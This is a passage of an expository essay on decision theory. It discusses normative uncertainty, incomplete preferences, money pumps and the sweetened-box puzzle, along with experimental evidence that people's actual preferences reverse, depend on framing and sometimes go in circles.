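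Carr proposes treating this as another kind of uncertainty and averaging over hypotheses about moral value. Suppose you can spare an animal 10 units of suffering by causing a person 2 units. You have a credence of 0.8 that a unit of animal suffering matters a tenth as much as a unit of human suffering, and a credence of 0.2 that they matter equally. The expected benefit, in human units, is 10 × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 2.8. This is more than the person's 2 units of suffering, so you should help the animal.

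But we could have measured everything in animal units. The benefit is then 10, and the expected cost is 2 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1) = 16.4, so you shouldn't help. In the first calculation we assumed that human suffering matters equally on both hypotheses, and in the second we assumed this about animal suffering. We need to justify one assumption or the other. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* argues that Carr's method still needs such justifications, even though it compares hypotheses rather than whole moral theories. It also argues that there is still a way to apply the method.

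### A question that no fact answers

Suppose that a realist is right about everything except which function is correct, and that the correct function is Cal's. Ruth learns that she ought to let the train hit the child. She could obey, but she could also pull the lever anyway, or stand there wondering what to do. In Risberg's less extreme example, you can prevent great suffering by telling a lie, but you learn that lying is wrong whatever the consequences. You now know what you ought to do, all things considered, but you may still not have decided whether to do it. Risberg concludes that "What ought I to do?" and "What shall I do?" are different questions.

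Yudkowsky imagines something similar, a great light in the sky announcing that pain is better than happiness. He says that following it would still be your own decision. He thinks the announcement would be wrong about what is right, because "right" refers to something else. Risberg thinks the problem remains even if the announcement is true.

Matti Eklund raised the issue with a different example, a community that uses a word, "ought*", in the same way that we use "ought", although the word applies to different acts. Its members do what they think they ought* to do, and they resent people who don't. If they all shared Cal's utility function, they might say that one ought* never to stop a train. Ruth might want to ask which of the two words people should go by. But perhaps we ought to go by "ought" and they ought* to go by "ought*", and neither answer gives Ruth what she was looking for.

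Risberg finds the same difficulty in more familiar cases. In Michael Zimmerman's version of the story about Jill, drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and her evidence supports C. An adviser tells her that she objectively ought to prescribe A, subjectively ought to prescribe B, and prospectively ought to prescribe C. Jill wants to know which "ought" she ought to act on. The adviser could pick one by a descriptive feature, such as that doctors usually follow it, but that wouldn't answer her question. If the adviser picks one by a normative feature, such as being the most important, we can ask whether it is objectively or subjectively the most important, and the same problem arises.

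Korsgaard imagines someone who doubts whether he must do what morality demands, so he is unimpressed to hear that he would be morally bad if he didn't. Parfit replied that if you should do something, it isn't an open question whether you should do it. Risberg agrees but thinks this doesn't help the doubter, who is trying to ask something else.

Risberg's explanation draws on Gibbard and on Justin Clarke-Doane, who gave a similar answer to Eklund's problem. Gibbard is a noncognitivist about "ought": he thinks that judging you ought to do something is roughly planning or intending to do it, rather than believing a fact. Risberg thinks claims about what you ought to do state facts, so he rejects this as an account of "ought", but he accepts it as an account of the question of what to do. You answer that question by forming an intention, and intentions are neither true nor false. So even someone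 who knew every fact, including every moral fact, might still have to decide what to do.

Another possible response to Eklund is that any word that guided people's lives the way "ought" does would have to apply to the same acts, which would make the community he describes impossible. The further question might also be real but impossible to express in any language, or there might be no further question, only what we ought to do and what we ought* to do. William FitzPatrick doubts that we understand what the alternative concepts would be. Risberg's example of the lie doesn't depend on such concepts, because we understand the view that lying is always wrong even if we reject it.

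If Risberg is right, it may seem odd that people spend so much time asking what they ought to do. He suggests that they haven't noticed the difference between the questions, that they are sometimes curious about morality for its own sake, and that most people want to do the right thing, so finding out what it is usually leads to a decision. He thinks that judging you ought to do something doesn't always make you do it. If it did, that would be a problem for his view.

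A defender of Parfit might still say that if Ruth knows what she ought to do all things considered and hasn't decided to do it, she is being irrational, not asking a question. Risberg replies that she can also ask whether to be irrational. This seems correct, but it would be equally correct of any standard, so it can't show that anything is wrong with this one. It shows only that knowing a standard is different from deciding to follow it.

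Ruth and Cal may decide quickly, because on the realist reading of utility their functions include everything that motivates them. Ruth would pull the lever even if she learned that she ought to let the train hit the child, since she cares only about suffering and not about doing what she ought. Cal would leave the lever alone even if he learned that he ought to pull it. Each function settles what its owner will try to do, but Ruth and Cal would not persuade each other, and if Risberg is right, no fact makes either decision the true answer to what to do.

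## Is it irrational to leave some options unranked?

Ruth and Cal can compare any two histories, but many people can't do this even with two holidays. *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) gives the example of a choice between all-expenses-paid trips, one to ski in the Alps and the other to the beach. Suppose Nora has thought hard about both and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to either trip would make her prefer it. But she doesn't prefer the ski trip when the dollar is added to it, or the beach trip when the dollar is added to that instead. She does care about the dollar, since she would rather have a ski trip with a dollar than the same trip without one. So Nora seems to have a preferential gap between the two trips, meaning that she prefers neither but isn't indifferent.

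Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. If we have described Nora correctly, no utility function u can represent her preferences:

1. She prefers neither trip, so u(ski) = u(beach).
2. She prefers the ski trip with a dollar to the ski trip without one, so u(ski + $1) > u(ski).
3. It follows that u(ski + $1) > u(beach), so she should prefer the ski trip with a dollar to the beach trip, but she doesn't.

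A small improvement to one option can also fail to settle choices that matter far more. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, imagine that a flood threatens your mother, an avalanche threatens your father, and you can save only one of them. You then remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not avalanche victims. If your mother died, you would rather have the counselling than not. If the two rescues were exactly equal in value, the counselling should therefore lead you to save your father, but it would be strange to save him for that reason.

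Bales and colleagues also argue that completeness is too demanding, because there are infinitely many possible outcomes and no finite person can form consistent preferences among all of them. But a short rule can rank infinitely many outcomes, as Ruth's rule that less suffering is better does. The argument still has force for people whose values don't reduce to a short rule, which is probably nearly everyone.

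### Running the argument backwards

Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the argument for a gap assumes transitivity. Someone more attached to completeness can use the same example to argue against transitivity. Nora prefers neither trip, so by completeness she is indifferent between them. By the same reasoning, she is indifferent between the beach trip and the ski trip with a dollar. Yet she prefers the ski trip with a dollar to the one without, so her preferences aren't transitive. One could also deny that a fully rational person would have Nora's preferences. Raleigh concludes that the example shows only that we can't accept her preferences as rational and also keep both completeness and transitivity. We need other arguments to decide which of the three to give up. He has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice,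 although he cites an experiment suggesting that most people violate it in cases like this.

Indifference sometimes fails to be transitive. Given a row of coffee cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, someone who can't taste the difference one grain makes may be indifferent between each cup and the next, but much prefer the first cup to the last. Nora's case seems different, since she has no trouble noticing a dollar.

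A utility function requires both axioms, so the three-line proof works whichever one Nora violates. A defender who wants Nora to have a utility function has to say either that her preferences are irrational or that she is wrong about what they are.

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, show that the small change needn't be an improvement. It could also make an option slightly worse, or make no difference to how good it is. In one of their examples, a music lover has no preference between a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and the first of two concerts that Bob Dylan gave in Amsterdam in 2009. She is indifferent between the two concerts, but she prefers the second one to the opera. If she were also indifferent between the first concert and the opera, transitivity would make her indifferent between the second concert and the opera, and she isn't.

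They also find that a condition weaker than transitivity, called Suzumura consistency, is enough to prove that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, though not where. Under this condition, an agent who ranks each option in a chain at least as high as the next must not prefer the last option to the first.

Nora could still have a complete ranking if she gave up this condition too. She would be indifferent between the beach trip and either version of the ski trip, but prefer the ski trip with a dollar to the one without. The ski trip with a dollar would then be a best option, because she would rank it at least as high as both of the others. But she would also be willing to swap it for the beach trip, swap that for the plain ski trip, and pay ten cents to get the dollar back. Van Hees and colleagues therefore suggest that cases like Nora's may be a problem for rational choice only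 if the agent's ranking is complete.

### Parity, vagueness or ignorance

The philosopher Ruth Chang, who has defended the small-improvement argument at length, thinks two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par". In her best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't seem more creative than Michelangelo. But Mozart was obviously more creative than a hopeless sculptor, and if that sculptor improved a little at a time, he could eventually be as creative as Michelangelo. Chang argues that one small improvement can't turn two artists we can compare into two we can't, so we must be able to compare Mozart with Michelangelo. Critics can reply that the same reasoning would prove that nobody goes bald, since losing one hair never makes a man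 bald.

John Broome compares these gaps to baldness because both may involve vagueness. A man losing his hair goes through a stage when it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that he is bald. Similarly, if we improved a dreadful ski trip in tiny steps until it was superb, it would start out worse than the beach trip and end up better, and for part of the way the comparison might be vague. Broome argued in 1997 that if this middle stage has no sharp beginning or end, the comparison is vague throughout it, and neither "the ski trip is better" nor "the beach trip is better" is plainly false at any point in it. Other philosophers have offered counterexamples to the principle he relied on. On Chang's view, both claims can be plainly false at once.

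Donald Regan argued in 1989 that a fully rational person in Nora's position would say only that she doesn't know which trip is better. This would explain why the dollar seems to matter so little. Suppose Nora thinks the ski trip could be worth up to $500 more or less to her than the beach trip, with every amount in that range equally likely. The ski trip then has a 50% chance of being better, and adding a dollar to it raises that chance only to 50.1%.

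But ignorance doesn't explain why it seems reasonable for her to choose either trip. She expects the two trips to be equally valuable on average, so if she treats uncertainty about her own values like any other uncertainty, she should take whichever trip comes with the dollar. If her estimates were less evenly balanced, one trip would have the higher expected value even without the dollar. To explain why she may choose either, we would have to add that her credences about her own values are imprecise.

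If Nora merely doesn't know which trip she should take, she has a complete utility function that settles the question. If Chang or Broome is right, she has no single utility function.

### Sets of utility functions

Leonard Savage, who wrote one of the founding works of modern decision theory, was tempted to let some acts be incomparable but suspected that the idea was "a blind alley" (Liu 2020, *Incomplete Preference and Indeterminate Comparative Probabilities*). Robert Aumann, a mathematician who later won the Nobel prize in economics, took up the idea in 1962. He called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, because it is hard to accept even as an ideal (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*).

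Aumann dropped completeness and kept transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. He showed that for lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, there is still a utility function that gives a higher expected utility to whichever of two lotteries the agent prefers, and equal expected utilities if she is indifferent between them. But one lottery can have a higher expected utility than another without her preferring it.

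For example, a function could give the ski trip 10 and the beach trip 6, and add 1 for the dollar. It respects Nora's preference for having the dollar, but it also ranks the ski trip above the beach trip, although she doesn't. Someone who maximized this function would never choose an option when Nora prefers another one on offer. The same would be true of a function that gave the ski trip 6 and the beach trip 10 and still added 1 for the dollar, so Aumann's theorem gives Nora no reason to follow one function rather than the other.

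Later theorists kept all of these functions instead of choosing one. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, under similar axioms, we can represent an agent's preferences by a set of utility functions. She ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The functions that agree with all the preferences she has are her admissible utility functions. For simplicity, we can represent Nora's by two of them:

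| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Ski trip | 10 | 6 |
| Ski trip and $1 | 11 | 7 |
| Beach trip | 6 | 10 |
| Beach trip and $1 | 7 | 11 |

Both functions rank the ski trip with a dollar above the ski trip without one. They rank it differently against the beach trip, so Nora has no preference between those two. Any weighted average of the two functions is also admissible, but adding these averages doesn't change which comparisons come out the same under every function.

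Nora also needs a rule for choosing between options when the functions disagree. One rule, maximality, works like the liberal rule for imprecise credences. It lets her choose any option unless she prefers another one on offer. A stricter rule lets her choose an option only if it is best according to at least one admissible function.

These rules can give different answers when there are three options. In an example based on one of Doody's, Nora can have apple pie, blueberries or cantaloupe cake. The pie scores 10 for taste and 0 for health, the blueberries score 0 for taste and 10 for health, and the cake scores 1 for each. Suppose her admissible functions are all the weighted averages of taste and health. The cake beats the pie only if taste has a weight below 1/10, and it beats the blueberries only if taste has a weight above 9/10. So she doesn't prefer the pie or the blueberries to the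 cake, and maximality permits her to have the cake. The stricter rule doesn't permit this, because no weighting makes the cake better than both. As with the two bets under imprecise credences, she would do better to toss a coin between the pie and the blueberries, since the toss is worth 5 on every weighting and the cake only 1.

### Trading down

People who leave some options unranked seem easy to exploit. Suppose Nora has a voucher for the ski trip with a dollar attached. A dealer offers to swap it for the beach trip, and she agrees, since she prefers neither. He then offers to swap the beach trip for the ski trip without the dollar, and she agrees for the same reason. She has now lost a dollar. If he charges her 50 cents to get the dollar back, he can repeat the swaps and take another 50 cents each round. Philosophers call this a money pump.

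A person with circular preferences is in a worse position, because they prefer every trade the dealer offers. Nora could have turned him down at any point. Doody thinks that pumps in which the agent is merely permitted to make the losing trades are much less serious than those that force the agent to lose. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) also note in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against circular preferences. Suzumura consistency doesn't protect Nora, though. It rules out pumps in which the agent ranks each new option at least as high as the last, but her swaps are between options she doesn't rank.

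Bales and colleagues mention a possible defence, which they trace to the economist Michael Mandler, in which agents take their past decisions into account. For example, Nora could refuse any option that is worse than one she has already turned down. She could still swap the ski trip plus a dollar for the beach trip, but she would then refuse to swap the beach trip for the ski trip alone.

One problem is that this makes the right choice depend on the past. Suppose Nora's sister Ida has the same preferences and won a voucher for the same beach trip in a raffle. If the dealer offers each of them a plain ski trip, Ida may accept and Nora may not, although they now have the same options. Many decision theorists think only what can still happen should matter. Nora could say that her past trades are part of the history she is choosing, but then she cares about how she trades as well as where she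 goes on holiday.

The rule also needs an exception for bad luck. If a storm destroys the beach resort, Nora may have to choose between the plain ski trip and staying at home. Both are worse than the ski trip with a dollar, which she turned down, so the rule would forbid both. The rule should apply only when at least one of her options doesn't violate it.

After the first swap, Nora has to act as if she preferred the beach trip to the plain ski trip, which a critic could call a concession. But she didn't have to act that way before the swap, and someone who had made the opposite choice wouldn't have to now. The money pump gives people with gaps in their rankings a reason to plan ahead or remember what they have given up, but it doesn't show that they must rank every pair of options.

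### The dollar in the box

Gaps cause more trouble when the outcomes are uncertain. In a puzzle that Caspar Hare published in 2010, someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two holiday vouchers goes into which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to one box while Nora watches. She can take either box, but she doesn't know how the coin landed.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened box | Ski trip and $1 | Beach trip and $1 |
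| Plain box | Beach trip | Ski trip |

On her first function, the sweetened box has an expected utility of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 7 = 9, and the plain box has 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 8. Her second function gives the same totals, so the sweetened box has the higher expected utility on both. But if the coin landed heads, Nora doesn't prefer the ski trip with a dollar to the beach trip, and if it landed tails, she doesn't prefer the beach trip with a dollar to the ski trip. So she knows that, however the coin landed, she doesn't prefer the prize in the sweetened box to the one in the plain box.

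Hare cautiously concludes that Nora must take the sweetened box. On his theory, prospectism, what you may choose depends only on the possible outcomes of each option and their probabilities. He points out that the dollar gives Nora a reason to take the sweetened box, and that she has no reason to take the plain one. He also compares the puzzle with a case in which there is only one box, containing one of the two vouchers, and she can take it with or without a dollar. She should obviously take the dollar in that case, and the possible outcomes and their probabilities are the same as in the original puzzle.

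Bales and colleagues think Nora may take either box. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, under which you may choose an option if its outcome in every state of the world is no worse than any alternative's outcome in that state. The principle doesn't permit Nora to refuse the dollar when there is only one box, because refusing would leave her worse off whichever voucher was inside.

They also object that Hare's comparison works only when the odds are balanced. Suppose the sweetened box has a 1/6 chance of containing the ski voucher and a 5/6 chance of containing the beach voucher, with the other voucher in the plain box. Nora's first function then gives the sweetened box about 7.7 and the plain box 9.3, while her second gives them 10.3 and 6.7. Because the functions rank the boxes differently, prospectism permits either box. But if there were only one box, with the same odds,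 she should still take the dollar. So the reason she must take the dollar with one box doesn't always apply with two. This weakens Hare's argument, but it isn't a counterexample to prospectism, which gives the right answer about the single box at any odds.

Bales and colleagues answer Hare's point about reasons with another example. After a fire, a charity offers you one of two boxes. One holds a voucher for a suit shop and the other a voucher for a casual clothes shop, but you don't know which is which. The charity adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the casual voucher is in the left box, a suit to each box. You would like a suit and the casual voucher much more than any other combination, so you should take the left box. But if you list the items separately, you might get anything from the right box that you might get from the left, plus the dollar. So you can't always weigh your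 reasons by listing items separately. Prospectism avoids this mistake because it evaluates whole outcomes. However, the example relies on the suit being worth more with casual clothes, whereas the dollar in Nora's box needn't be worth more with either holiday.

Hare considered an argument that Nora may choose the plain box. On this argument, she wouldn't prefer the sweetened box if she could see inside both, so she needn't prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always copy the attitudes of a better-informed self. Suppose both boxes contain a ski voucher and a coin toss decides which of them also contains a dollar. Nora knows that she would prefer one of the boxes if she could see inside, but she should be indifferent between them until she can. Jill's choice of drug A is another example.

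To argue for the sweetened box, Francis and Gustafsson add a third box, which contains the ski voucher if the coin landed heads and the beach voucher if tails. The sweetened box always contains the same voucher as the third box plus a dollar, so Nora prefers the sweetened box to the third. If she is indifferent between the third box and the original plain box, transitivity implies that she prefers the sweetened box to the plain one.

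She should be indifferent between them if it doesn't matter to her which trip goes with heads and which with tails. To show this, they use an outcome that is worse than both trips in every respect, such as staying at home. Consider four gambles with three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Ski | Beach | Home |
| Gamble 2 | Home | Beach | Ski |
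| Gamble 3 | Beach | Home | Ski |
| Gamble 4 | Beach | Ski | Home |

Each gamble is the same as the one above it, except that staying at home and one of the trips have swapped places. Nora has no gap between staying at home and either trip, so these swaps shouldn't matter to her. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. These have the same outcome in state 3, and the sure-thing principle implies that she can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Without state 3, both gambles give an even chance of each trip, with the trips in opposite states. So she should be indifferent between these two reduced gambles as well.

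Doody doesn't think the arguments for Competitiveness are decisive, but he gives a case that is harder for prospectism to handle. Suppose Nora can either pay ten cents for the sweetened box, which leaves her with a holiday and 90 cents, or roll a die for free. If the die lands on one, she gets the plain box, and otherwise she gets the sweetened box. Rolling gives her a holiday and a 5/6 chance of a dollar, which is worth about 83 cents on average. Her chance of getting each holiday is the same whether she pays or rolls, so every admissible function favours paying, as long as she values small sums in proportion to their size.

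But if she rolls and the die doesn't land on one, she gets the same holiday as if she had paid, and ten cents more. If it does land on one, she gets the other holiday, which she doesn't think is worse. So rolling never leads to a worse outcome than paying, and five times out of six it leads to a better one. Doody thinks this makes it permissible to roll, but prospectism implies that it isn't.

It would be going too far to say that Nora must roll. Imagine three equally likely states and three gambles:

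- Gamble X gives her the ski trip with a dollar, the beach trip and the ski trip, in that order.
- Gamble Y gives her the ski trip, the ski trip with a dollar and the beach trip.
- Gamble Z gives her the beach trip, the ski trip and the ski trip with a dollar.

X is better than Y in the first state and never worse, Y is better than Z in the second state and never worse, and Z is better than X in the third state and never worse. If she had to prefer every gamble that is sometimes better and never worse, she would have to prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, which is circular. Doody therefore says only that she may choose such a gamble. Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons for this permission are equally good reasons for an obligation. On their view, she should consider the respects in which outcomes are better or worse. The attractions of snow and sea cancel out over all the states, and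 she gets more money on average if she pays for the box.

Doody admits that the alternatives to prospectism have problems too. Suppose we combine the two verdicts, so that Nora must take the sweetened box in Hare's puzzle but may roll the die in Doody's. If we put two dollars in the first box and one in the second, she should take the first. But if we replace the single dollar with a lottery ticket that has a minute chance of winning a million, and that she likes less than a dollar, she may take the second box, because it is never worse and might be much better. Putting something less valuable in the second box has made it more acceptable. Doody isn't optimistic about finding a general theory without serious drawbacks.

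### Preferring a gamble to something better than its prizes

Lederman's objection to sets of utility functions doesn't depend on which outcomes occur in which states. Suppose Nora can also go on a city break, which has a utility of 7.5 on both her functions. She doesn't prefer the ski trip to the city break, because the ski trip has a utility of only 6 on her second function. Nor does she prefer the beach trip to the city break, because the beach trip has a utility below 7.5 on her first function. But tossing a coin between the ski trip and the beach trip has an expected utility of 8 on both functions. So she should prefer the toss to the city break, even though she will go on only one of the two trips and doesn't prefer either of them to the city break.

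Lederman finds this implausible and proposes an axiom, Negative Dominance, to rule it out. Under this axiom, you prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Everyone with complete preferences who chooses sensibly satisfies it. The axiom allows Nora to take the sweetened box in Hare's puzzle, because she prefers the ski trip with a dollar to the plain ski trip, which the other box might contain.

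But Negative Dominance conflicts with independence, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For example, a woman who trades apples and oranges might have gaps between some trades but be neutral about risk when only one fruit is at stake. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is then as good to her as no trade, and the same goes for oranges. By independence, she is also indifferent between no trade and a gamble with four equally likely outcomes: gaining four apples, losing four apples, gaining four oranges and losing four oranges.

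Now suppose the gamble also gives her four oranges if she loses four apples, and four apples if she loses four oranges. She must prefer this improved gamble to no trade. She now has a 50% chance of gaining four apples, in which case she is equally likely to lose four oranges or none. To her, that case is as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges for certain. Otherwise she gains four oranges and is equally likely to lose four apples or none, which to her is as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples for certain. So by independence she must prefer an even chance of these two certain trades to no trade. But she may well prefer neither of them to no trade, in which case she violates Negative Dominance.

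Lederman gives up independence and proves that there is a consistent theory without it. Francis and Gustafsson give up Negative Dominance instead. In their example, you can choose either a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The toss gives you $150,000 and 30 days on average. If you value both money and days in proportion to their amount, it makes sense to prefer the first job to the toss, even if you have no preference between it and either of the other two jobs. This seems right if you care about money and time off for their own sake, and care how jobs rank overall only because of them. But the argument trades off chances in the way that independence requires, so it may not persuade someone who already shares Lederman's doubts. That person could also reject Francis and Gustafsson's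 proof about the boxes, which uses the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, and still take the dollar.

### Where the admissible functions agree

When an agent can't rank two options, her preferences between outcomes don't always determine which options will do. So a defender of the original claim can't always treat these gaps like ties, where "either will do" is a definite answer. Nora may eat the cantaloupe cake under one rule but not under another. Hare disagrees with Bales and colleagues about whether she may take the plain box, even though they agree about what she prefers when she knows what she will get. As with Newcomb's problem, the defender has to add a rule for choosing, and philosophers don't agree on one.

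If Nora knows what each option will lead to, there is no such dispute about comparisons on which all her admissible functions agree. For example, she should take the ski trip with a dollar rather than the ski trip without one. For gambles, Hare, like Francis and Gustafsson, holds that she should follow the functions wherever they agree. But Bales and colleagues, Doody, and Lederman each describe cases in which she needn't.

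Ana's values could have gaps too. Suppose her dead friend's daughter would find great comfort in his diaries. Some of Ana's admissible functions rank keeping her promise to burn them above comforting the daughter, and others rank it below, so it is indeterminate which is better. But all of them rank both options above reading the diaries out of curiosity and then burning them. Ana therefore shouldn't read and then burn them, even if her values don't settle whether to burn them unread or give them to the daughter.

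## Why do people's actual preferences not form a utility function?

Nora leaves some options unranked, but the preferences she does have are consistent, so a set of utility functions can represent them. Psychologists and economists have tested whether real people's preferences are even this consistent. In many experiments, people rank the same two options differently depending on how the experimenter asks the question or words the options.

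### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. The "P bet" offered a high probability of a modest prize, and the "$ bet" offered a lower probability of a large one. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet on its own.

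Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded one student's answers about two bets. The P bet had a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points and a 1/36 chance of losing 100. The $ bet had an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points and a 25/36 chance of losing 150. Their average payoffs are about 386 and 385 points. The student chose the P bet all three times he was offered the pair. He also priced each bet three times, asking 400 points for the P bet every time, and 500, 650 and then 550 for the $ bet.

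If we take his final prices at face value, he is indifferent between the $ bet and 550 points, and between the P bet and 400 points. He also prefers more points to fewer. A utility function u would therefore need u($ bet) = u(550) > u(400) = u(P bet). But he chose the P bet, so it would also need u(P bet) > u($ bet), and no function can satisfy both requirements.

An experimenter could sell the student the $ bet for 550 points, let him swap it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for 400. He would then be 150 points poorer and own neither bet. Unlike Nora, who was merely willing to make the swaps her dealer offered, this student prefers the bet he swaps for.

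In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between imaginary bets and then named selling prices. Of these students, 127 always reversed their preference, pricing the $ bet higher whenever they had chosen the P bet. Most students (83%) never made the opposite reversal. In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. This reduced the reversals, but 46 of 66 students still made the predicted kind at a higher rate than the opposite kind. In the third, 14 students received long individual instructions and played the bets for money on a roulette wheel. Six always reversed after choosing a P bet, and five sometimes did. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

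The economists Grether and Plott wrote in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) that they had designed their experiments to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. One of their suspicions was that people had too little reason to think carefully. But students priced the $ bet higher after 56% of their choices of the P bet when they had no money at stake, and after 70% when they did.

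These reversals violate transitivity if people who price a bet at 550 points really are indifferent between the bet and 550 points. In 1990, Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this by also offering people a fixed sum between their two prices, which for the student above might have been 475 points. His prices imply that he would rather have the $ bet than 475 points, and 475 points than the P bet. If he chose accordingly, his choices would be circular. If he instead took the 475 points over the $ bet, his choices would be consistent and his price for the $ bet would have been too high. Only about a tenth of the reversals involved circular choices, and most came from overpricing the $ bet.

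Reversals therefore mainly cast doubt on an assumption behind von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that the agent has a single preference relation. This student seems to have one for choosing and another for pricing. Each might satisfy the axioms on its own, but the axioms don't determine which one is his.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a program that would save 200 people and a program with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first program. Another group of 155 chose between a program under which 400 people would die and a program with a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. In that group, only 22% chose the first program.

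If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so both groups had the same options. Each student saw only one version, so no student gave inconsistent answers. But if the groups were alike, at least 72 − 22 = 50% of the students would have preferred the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other.

This is a problem for any utility function defined on outcomes, because such a function gives one number to a history in which 200 people live and 400 die, however anyone describes it. Maurice counted two ways of staying at home as different outcomes, and he could explain why the difference mattered to him. Counting "200 saved" and "400 dead" as different outcomes to save the function is harder to defend, because hardly anyone thinks the wording of a public health announcement matters more than who survives.

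In 2014, dozens of laboratories in the Many Labs project repeated a set of famous experiments, including this one, on more than 6,000 people. They found the effect again, at about half its original size. Researchers still dispute what it means. David Mandel argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case the options weren't the same, and he found no effect when he wrote "exactly 200". Other researchers clarified the wording in a different way and still found an effect. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from people reasonably interpreting an ambiguous sentence. Wording and order can also affect moral judgments, which a later section discusses.

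Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cite this work as evidence that individuals have incoherent preferences, along with a 1953 paper by the economist Maurice Allais. In the usual version of Allais's problem, you first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. You then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million first and then the 10% chance of $5 million. But the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each. Under the independence axiom, removing it should not change which option you prefer, so these preferences violate the axiom.

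### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

In the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta how much their households would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning. Some shoppers read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, others 20,000 and others 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity.

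Someone who thinks saving 200,000 birds is no better than saving 2,000 doesn't violate any of the axioms, and can still have a complete and transitive ranking. The bounded utility functions in an earlier section also gave less and less weight to each further life. But few people would defend a ranking that gave no weight to 198,000 birds, and it is hard to imagine the same shoppers choosing the smaller number if both programs cost $80. Kahneman suggested that people who answer such questions picture a single bird soaked in oil and put a price on how the picture makes them feel. If so, their answers don't measure how much they value the birds.

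The survey was part of a legal fight over the *Exxon Valdez*, a tanker that spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. Economists used surveys of this kind to estimate the damage, and Exxon paid for research into whether they could be trusted. Richard Carson and Michael Hanemann, who had worked on Alaska's own survey, were among the critics of the bird study. Critics objected that the shoppers had filled in short questionnaires at a mall, and that the questionnaires described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so shoppers who noticed the percentages would have seen three problems of much the same size. Carson also reviewed other surveys and found that in most of them people offered more for larger benefits. Desvousges and colleagues replied in 2012 that an increase can be statistically significant and still far too small.

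It is hard to say how large an increase would be enough, because a utility function may flatten out at any point. The bird study is therefore weaker evidence than the reversals. It shows that answers to one kind of question can be almost unrelated to the number of birds, and the other surveys suggest that a better questionnaire can partly correct this.

### Do people's preferences go round in circles?

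In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) set out to produce circular preferences by exploiting a common shortcut. Suppose an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable. If two candidates' scores differ by no more than 3 points, she hires the more experienced one, and otherwise the one with the higher score. Xi, Yan and Zoe score 120, 123 and 126, and Xi is the most experienced and Zoe the least. The employer prefers Xi to Yan and Yan to Zoe because their scores are close, but she prefers Zoe to Xi because their scores differ by 6 points.

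Tversky made five gambles that might tempt people to use a similar rule:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards gave the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability easy to ignore. Tversky screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who seemed likely to choose intransitively. Over five weekly sessions, each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time.

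Tversky counted an option as preferred if the student chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight students were intransitive, and he reported statistically significant results for five. In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from 36 in a similar way, chose between imaginary college applicants. About 31% of the sets of three applicants produced circular majorities, while a transitive model predicted about 20%.

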